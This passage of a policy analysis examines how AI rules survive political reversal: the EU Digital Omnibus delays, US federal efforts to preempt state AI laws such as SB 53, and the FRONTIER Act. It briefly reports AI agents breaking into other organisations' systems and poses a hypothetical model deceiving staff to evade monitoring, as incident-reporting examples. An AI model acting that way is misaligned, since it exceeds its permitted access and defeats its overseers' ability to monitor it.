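Revoking a regulation does not necessarily excuse earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution over a wartime price rule that the government had since revoked, because the statute behind the rule was still in force. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the AI Diffusion Rule, is also still in force.

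A prosecution would still probably fail. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river could defend itself by showing that the government's regulations had misled it. An exporter could make a stronger argument, since the Commerce Department had publicly told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The risk of liability may have led some companies to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, as Pillsbury advised, but a future government would have little power to punish those that did not.

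Companies that relied on the suspension would have a weaker case against a new rule on future sales. An agency that changes its policy normally has to consider the people who relied on the old one, and courts can strike down a change that ignores them. Because Congress exempted export controls from most of this review, a chipmaker that had built business in the former middle tier would have few grounds to sue. It would have to lobby instead, with the support of governments that had planned their data centres around American chips.

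Chips already delivered are a harder problem. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By the measure in US export law, either purchase is larger than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for a whole country through 2027. A later administration could restrict the resale of these chips but could not easily get them back. Counting them towards a new cap might put both countries over the limit on the first day, while ignoring them would reward the countries that bought early.

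## Which EU AI Act duties the Digital Omnibus delayed and which it kept

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by at least a year but barely changed its duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU reopened its own law two years after passing it, whereas Biden's order and AI Diffusion Rule were undone by a new president. Parliament and the national governments could have weakened any part of the Act, so the parts they left alone are some evidence of which AI rules last.

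### From a movable start date to a fixed one

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's adoption, reports ten packages in that effort since February 2025, on subjects from chemicals to cars. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that the AI changes could save about €297 to €433 million. The Commission did no impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical.

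Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission decided that companies had enough help to comply, such as technical standards or official guidelines. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, would have begun six months after that decision, and duties for AI built into products, such as medical devices, twelve months after it. If the Commission decided late or not at all, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

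Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and turned its final deadlines into fixed start dates. For stand-alone systems, any Commission decision before 2 June 2027 would have started the duties sooner, so the fixed dates give companies the longest delay the proposal allowed. Companies also know when to be ready, whereas under the proposal they might have had only six months' notice.

Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still arguing over the list of products covered by EU safety law. They reached a political agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

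The delayed duties mostly affect companies that make or use specialised systems, and many of those companies are European. Critics saw the deal as Europe caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), but that description fits the delayed duties poorly. Makers of industrial machinery gained the most, because the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

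Parliament and the Council also rejected or softened some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to teach their staff about AI and have governments encourage training instead. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union still requires companies to support such training, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission also proposed giving existing AI generators until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but the final law set the deadline in December 2026.

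| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
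| Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

The delay will be permanent for some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems sold before the new start date have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them later. The exemption covers a whole product line, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

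An exemption like this would be dangerous in a halt. If a ban on large training runs exempted every model finished before a certain date, developers would rush to finish their largest models by then, and each postponement would give them more time.

### What the late amendment meant for companies

The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August. White & Case note that lawmakers separated the AI changes from a larger package on data and privacy law so that they would pass in time. The rest of that package is still under negotiation.

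For eight months, a company that sold high-risk software had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. If it stopped work and the talks on moving the deadline failed, it would be selling an unlawful product and could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If it carried on and the deadline moved, it would have paid for tests and paperwork more than a year early. It might also have to redo some of the work, because the technical standards were unfinished.

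The political agreement in May made a delay very likely but did not change the law. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* advised companies to keep following the legislation and draw up a compliance plan. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, told compliance teams to record that their plans relied on a "provisionally agreed text", which would at least let a company show a regulator why it was not ready.

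The risk of a fine in August was lower than it seemed because many member states had not yet set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the high-risk duties. The lack of these authorities was also one of the official reasons for the delay. Companies that did nothing were therefore better off than those that had prepared on time.

The preamble to the Omnibus says the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays", but a preamble creates no duty by itself. If the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for postponing the December 2027 deadline. The same could happen to a compute cap with a distant start date. Developers who expected a delay would keep building data centres, and could then cite the money they had spent as a reason to delay the cap.

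### What changed for frontier models

Most of what the Omnibus delayed has little to do with a halt. The high-risk duties govern the use of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, schools and policing, and a halt would leave most of that AI in use. The delay may harm job applicants rejected by a biased system, but it does not help anyone build superintelligence.

The duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk are much more relevant. Their developers have to test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. That can give officials some warning while a training run is still under way. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older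 models comply.

The Omnibus changed one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models. Article 56(6) had let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission can now only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Signing the 2025 code, which companies helped write, is voluntary, and supporters of a halt lose a possible way to extend it to companies that refused to sign. The loss is small because the Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

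The Omnibus did not change the duties themselves, the compute threshold or the fines. It also left in place the Commission's power to change the threshold, which runs until August 2029 and then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now also the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement. The Commission had proposed to define the office's powers over these systems later, in a separate act, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. During an inspection, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its rooms. They can impose daily penalties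 of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

An authority enforcing a halt would want powers like these, but they apply only within the EU, and most frontier developers train their models in the United States. Until the high-risk duties for these systems begin in December 2027, the AI Office can use its new powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

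Parliament and the Council also added two bans to the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans also cover a general image generator if users can predictably make it produce such material and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions. They also prohibit people from using AI for these purposes.

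These bans don't cover superintelligence, but they show that the EU can prohibit a kind of AI quickly. Lawmakers added them to a bill already under way, and they applied within 13 months of the original proposal. A ban on superintelligence could go into the same article of the Act, but it would have to cover development, which is the dangerous part. The new bans cover selling and using a system, and the preamble specifically allows companies to develop the underlying capability.

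### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. The Commission can now evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

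The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

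*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. It dates the requests to 1 September, but that was probably the day the Commission publicly confirmed them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), from a Spanish technology site, describes two sets of questions. One covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data.

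The Commission sharpened its language in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier also said the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties six weeks earlier.

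In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The companies had already volunteered some documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

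The AI Office reported on its enforcement work to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The office began work within a month of getting its powers, which is fast for a new regulator. Its only known steps so far are requests for information, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model. Through these requests, officials who might one day have to enforce a halt can learn how the largest developers test and secure their models. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. In the United States, no federal agency has regularly required such answers from frontier developers since Trump revoked Biden's order.

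Staffing may become the main limit on enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks under the Omnibus would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and that it could reassign 15 of them from other work. The final law provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. A future Commission could therefore weaken enforcement by leaving posts empty.

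### Whether the frontier duties are sturdy or merely cheap

The Omnibus left the frontier duties in place even though companies had asked the EU to delay them, which offers some encouragement to people who want to base a halt on existing law. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models. Regnier replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, but not the frontier duties.

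The Commission gave two reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. Their standards were unfinished, and they depend on authorities in 27 countries, many of which were late. Neither problem affected the frontier duties, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025 and the AI Office alone enforces these duties. A halt that a single agency enforced through a compute threshold would avoid both problems too.

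Negotiators agreed on the text in May, before the OpenAI incident came to light in July, so public alarm about the agent incidents does not explain why the frontier duties survived. The fact that these duties were already in force is not a sufficient explanation either, because lawmakers softened the duty to train staff even though it had applied since February 2025.

A sceptic would say that the Omnibus kept the frontier duties because they had not yet burdened anyone much. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, three months after negotiators settled the Omnibus text. The duties also resemble what the largest developers already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, though Meta refused. By contrast, the high-risk duties would have affected thousands of companies, including European manufacturers with close ties to their governments.

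The sceptic's account is more convincing. When the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, penalties for breaching the frontier duties were still a year away, so the refusal put little burden on developers. The Omnibus is good evidence that a central regulator and a finished rulebook protect a law from delays caused by poor preparation, but it is little evidence of whether the duties would survive a determined campaign by the companies they bind. A halt would cost those companies far more than the AI Act does, so they would fight it much harder.

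A large fine or an order to take a popular model off the European market would better test whether the frontier duties will last. The American government would probably support the developer, since resisting foreign regulation of American companies is already part of CAISI's job. The Commission is also reviewing all of its digital laws in a "Digital Fitness Check", which could give opponents another chance to amend the Act. If the Commission only asks questions, the frontier duties may well stay in force for many years, because developers will have little reason to oppose them.

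## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A new president can revoke an executive order or ignore a regulation, but states control their own laws, so those laws are a good test of whether AI rules can survive federal opposition. Since May 2025, House Republicans, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have each tried to override state AI laws. Congress has not passed any of the bills to do so, and California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. But New York and Colorado weakened their own laws over the same period, and the most serious threat to SB 53 may now be a federal safety bill with stricter duties than California's.

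### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by a single vote. One section would have barred states from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that treat AI like everything else, such as ordinary fraud statutes. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, writes that the section would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". As a federal statute, it would have bound every state from the day Trump signed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards she had not known about the section.

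In the Senate, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of broadband grants. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. This version had much less legal force, because a state could keep its laws by turning down the money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years, then withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

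eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* puts the defeat down to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates that opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he no longer had a majority for it, and few senators wanted to hold up a tax bill over AI. The vote is good evidence that Congress will not easily preempt state laws while offering nothing in exchange. It is weaker evidence that 99 senators would defend any particular state law.

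The White House next tried to add the ban to a defence bill, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Unlike the budget bill, a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it would have needed some Democratic support. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December 2025, and state laws were unaffected.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

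On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever is left of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme after they have paid for internet connections.

The order could not cancel a state law on its own. The Constitution places only itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and an instruction from the president to federal officials is none of these.

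The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused because its own rules barred a further appeal, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Trump had a weaker legal basis than Bush, who could cite a treaty, because no federal AI statute addressed SB 53.

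The order can still cause trouble for states by having federal lawyers challenge their laws in court. Those lawyers have to rely on existing law, though, and their arguments against SB 53 would vary in strength. They could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court made that argument much harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

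A free-speech argument would be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety frameworks, and a developer could claim that California is again forcing companies to speak. The developer would be the natural plaintiff, since the speech is its own. California could more easily defend requiring confidential accident reports to state officials than requiring public statements.

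The funding threat is also legally doubtful. Congress did not mention AI when it created the broadband programme in 2021. During Trump's first term, a federal appeals court stopped him from withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised that condition. But a lawsuit takes time, and a poor rural state might drop an AI bill rather than risk its broadband money.

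The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress, in effect an admission that an order was not enough. The result was the White House framework of 20 March 2026, which called for a single national standard. The framework is a list of recommendations with no legal force, so states could ignore it until Congress acted on them.

### What the states did in the meantime

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws, though any bills it deterred cannot be counted. By June 2026, six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That May, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which Trahan calls the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. Tech companies also lost a fight over state rules in Connecticut, as Broadband Breakfast's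 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed ten weeks before Trump's order, already allowed for federal rules on reporting accidents. If state officials decide that a federal rule is at least as strict as California's, a developer can comply by following the federal rule, without sending the report to California. SB 53 also preempts new city and county rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

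New York weakened its law before it took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul, whom technology companies had lobbied, agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers amended it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language from SB 53. They also moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

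Hochul and the legislature kept a requirement to report accidents within 72 hours and created an office to oversee developers. But they dropped the ban on dangerous releases, which was the part of the act closest to a halt because it would have let New York object to a model before anyone used it. Hochul had been negotiating for months when Trump signed his order, so federal pressure explains at most part of the change. Trahan writes that the governor now wants to build on the act.

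Colorado retreated further. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing did not discriminate, and to assess the risks of those systems. Trump's order had singled out the law, and Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, as did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement (SB 26-189, according to Tech Jack Solutions) that mostly requires companies to notify people. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

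The federal government got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. But the lawsuits may have mattered less than their timing suggests. Polis had publicly asked for changes on the day he signed the original act, and in August 2025 lawmakers had already delayed its start from February to June 2026. Local companies disliked the law, and it had not yet taken effect, so few people had anything to lose from its repeal. Because no judge ruled, the Colorado suits are little guide to how a federal challenge to SB 53 would end.

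A president can't easily remove a state law, but the state itself can rewrite it fairly easily. In most states, including California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, one party controls the governorship and both legislative chambers, so a law can often be amended if a few leaders change their minds. Companies can also threaten to move jobs elsewhere, which worries governors more than it worries Congress.

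### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, tried a different approach with Trahan on 4 June 2026. They published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state laws and replace them with federal duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, accident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification among the draft's subjects. Developers could pay up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call.

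The discussion draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. It had no legal force, but if Congress had passed it, it would have displaced the state laws it covered as fully as the moratorium, in a narrower area and for less time.

Sources disagreed on whether the draft bill would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the laws, but did not explain how that differed from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, concluded that the wording could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, because a duty to publish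 a safety framework is plainly a rule about developing AI.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as "cooperative federalism", comparing it to the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This would be an improvement on Biden's reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule, which only the federal government could enforce. However, the comparison overstates the power states would have had, because the Clean Air Act lets them set stricter limits on factory pollution than the federal ones, and the draft would not have let them set stricter rules for AI developers.

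Safety groups objected to this. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reports. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state that week. The Institute for Law & AI said Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

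In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the framework must survive changes in Congress and administrations, and that only a law written by both parties could. They have a point, but such a compromise also makes the limits on states hard to repeal, even if a later Congress finds the federal duties too weak.

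### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Trump's order had asked the commission to explain when state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deception. According to Broadband Breakfast, the commission proposed to treat laws such as Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever they conflict with federal rules. Colorado had replaced the act by then.

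Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a court can set aside a state rule even if Congress has not mentioned state law. It can do so when a company cannot obey both the state rule and federal law, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. That decision belongs to the court. An agency's policy statement tells companies how the agency reads the law but does not bind anyone outside the agency. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its labelling rules preempted state lawsuits.

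EPIC told the FTC that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. That is true of a policy statement, but some of the commission's formal regulations can preempt state law. The FTC's theory also fits California's SB 53 badly. The law requires developers to write safety frameworks and report accidents, which they can do without changing any of their models' answers.

### The FRONTIER Act

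Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026). The bill grew out of the part of the June draft on the Commerce Department. The sponsors say they spent seven weeks revising the text and narrowing its preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes statements from Congress.

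The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

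The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

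Two of the details would discourage supporters of a halt. The emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could no longer try to stop a dangerous project on that ground under the Defense Production Act or another old statute. Officials could also raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. As better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute, even a fixed threshold would miss more of them, and raising it would miss still more.

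Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and accident reports. States could still protect children, decide what their own agencies buy, and regulate companies that merely use AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315.

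The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no end date. Section 9(b) does not appear to cover the strictest step a state could take, a ban on very large training runs, because such a ban would not be a rule about transparency, audits or accident reports. A court might still find that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

Several critics of the June draft liked the new bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed it.

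*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, found a serious gap because nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency duties as compelled speech, the ban on state laws could remain in force permanently. Courts usually try to save whatever they can of a statute, so this could well happen. Congress could fix the gap by adding one sentence ending the preemption if the federal duties end.

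A hostile administration could produce much the same result without a court ruling by not enforcing the federal duties while states remained barred from imposing their own. The sponsors respond that state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day.

That answer is only partly convincing. If the federal attorney general sues first, no state may sue over the same violation. If the federal attorney general sues second, the state's case stops and can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision. An administration that wanted to shield a company could therefore take over a state's case and settle it cheaply. State enforcement would work best when the federal government had lost interest in enforcing the law, rather than when it wanted to protect a company. And only the federal attorney general could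 enforce an emergency order.

### One accident report under three kinds of preemption

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, though nobody has been hurt. Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident, and the developer has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

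The House version of the moratorium would have made this duty unenforceable until July 2035. SB 53 regulates AI models specifically, so the exception for general laws would not have covered it. Congress offered no federal duty in its place, so the developer would not have had to tell anyone. Under Cruz's version in the Senate, California could have kept the duty by refusing its share of the $500 million.

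Whether section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would void SB 53 depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. California could argue that SB 53 survives because its obligations date from 2025, and that only later state laws are void. A developer could answer that the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and that a ban on enforcing makes most sense if it covers existing laws. The sponsors' summary is not law, but it supports the developer's reading, and a judge would probably agree.

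If the FRONTIER Act overrides SB 53, it would impose a stricter federal duty in its place. The developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. California's attorney general could opt in to receive the report. The FRONTIER Act also defines incidents more broadly. It includes the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt, whereas SB 53 includes these only if someone dies or is injured.

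The bill's timing could leave a gap in reporting, however. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the system through which developers send their reports. For up to six months, or longer if the department missed its deadline, the developer in this example might owe a report to neither government. It would still have to tell the police about an imminent danger to life. Safety frameworks would have a similar gap of up to a year. The largest developers would probably keep their existing frameworks online, but no law would require them to.

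Floor preemption would preserve SB 53 only where it is stricter than the federal act. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour one, and its definition is narrower, so this part of SB 53 would probably be preempted even under this version, the most favorable to states. But California could then pass a 24-hour deadline for every incident, which it could not do under section 9(b).

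| Rule in force | Deadline for the report | Who receives it | Could California set a stricter deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | None | Nobody | No |
| FRONTIER Act with section 9(b), if it displaces SB 53 | 72 hours | Commerce Department, and the state's attorney general on request | No |
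| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | 72 hours | Commerce Department, and the state's attorney general on request | Yes |

New York's deadline is also 72 hours, so it is neither stronger nor weaker than the federal one. The comparison would be much harder if a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of accident, or required developers to report to its own officials as well as to Washington. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Unless Congress names someone, judges would decide case by case, and developers would have to follow both sets of rules until a judge ruled.

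### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. On 19 November Trahan, the leading Democratic author of a federal AI law, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. Less than six months earlier, Trahan had proposed a ceiling on state rules in section 9(b). The revised outline replaces that section with floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules.

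Trahan's revision would strengthen the federal duties too. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as accidents. If a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risks adequately, the government could order it to fix specific problems or pause its models. The July bill sets a stricter test, "imminent" risk, so officials could act earlier under Trahan's version. Trahan also wants the law to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

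Trahan reads the election as a demand for AI rules. Voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. This is weak evidence about frontier laws, because people may vote against a data centre over noise or electricity prices without having a view on safety audits. The results do suggest that a member of Congress would take a risk by voting to cancel state AI laws without offering anything in return.

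The existing bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce the revised version as a new bill. It will need 60 Senate votes to end debate, including some from Republicans, and then Trump's signature. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, and a floor that lets California go further is close to the opposite. He remains president until January 2029, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

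Once Republicans lose their majorities, they can no longer pass a broad moratorium, and Democrats cannot pass minimum federal standards without Trump's support. This deadlock would leave SB 53 in force and allow the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January as planned. Other states could copy either law.

Trump and the Democrats could also strike a bargain, since he wants to limit the states and many Democrats want stronger federal safety rules. OpenAI's blueprint offers an industry version of the same trade. Trahan accepted preemption in June and again in July, when Republicans controlled Congress and she had less to bargain with. Democrats can now ask for more, but they still have a reason to trade some state powers for federal ones because Trump can veto a bill. For someone who wants a halt, the trade might be worthwhile if the federal law included a usable power to stop a developer, and if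 the states recovered their powers whenever the federal government failed to use it.

The election does not affect the task force or the FTC, which answer to the president's appointees. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether either would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. If California lost in court, the ruling could override SB 53, which Congress has so far refused to do. A win for California would make other states bolder. Until there is a ruling, a state that passes a frontier law has to budget for litigation as well as enforcement.

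## Whether the surviving laws could stop AI development

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for the largest models have survived the rollback so far. But a law is of limited use in a halt if it gives nobody the power to stop anything. When the US government took a frontier model off the market in 2026, it used an export-control statute instead of an AI law.

### What the state laws allow

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report accidents to the state, and send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could matter most for a halt, because a company might use its most capable model privately for months before selling it. They are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity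 Integration Center*. The public cannot request the summaries or the accident reports, but officials can pass accident reports to the governor, state lawmakers and the federal government, according to the California Legislature's text of the law.

California has much more power to get information from AI developers than to control what they do. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

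The provision of SB 53 that comes closest to a halt requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to pause training when a model gains a dangerous ability, continuing to train would break the law. But the developer can rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it broke the promise instead, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but the largest training runs cost hundreds of times as much.

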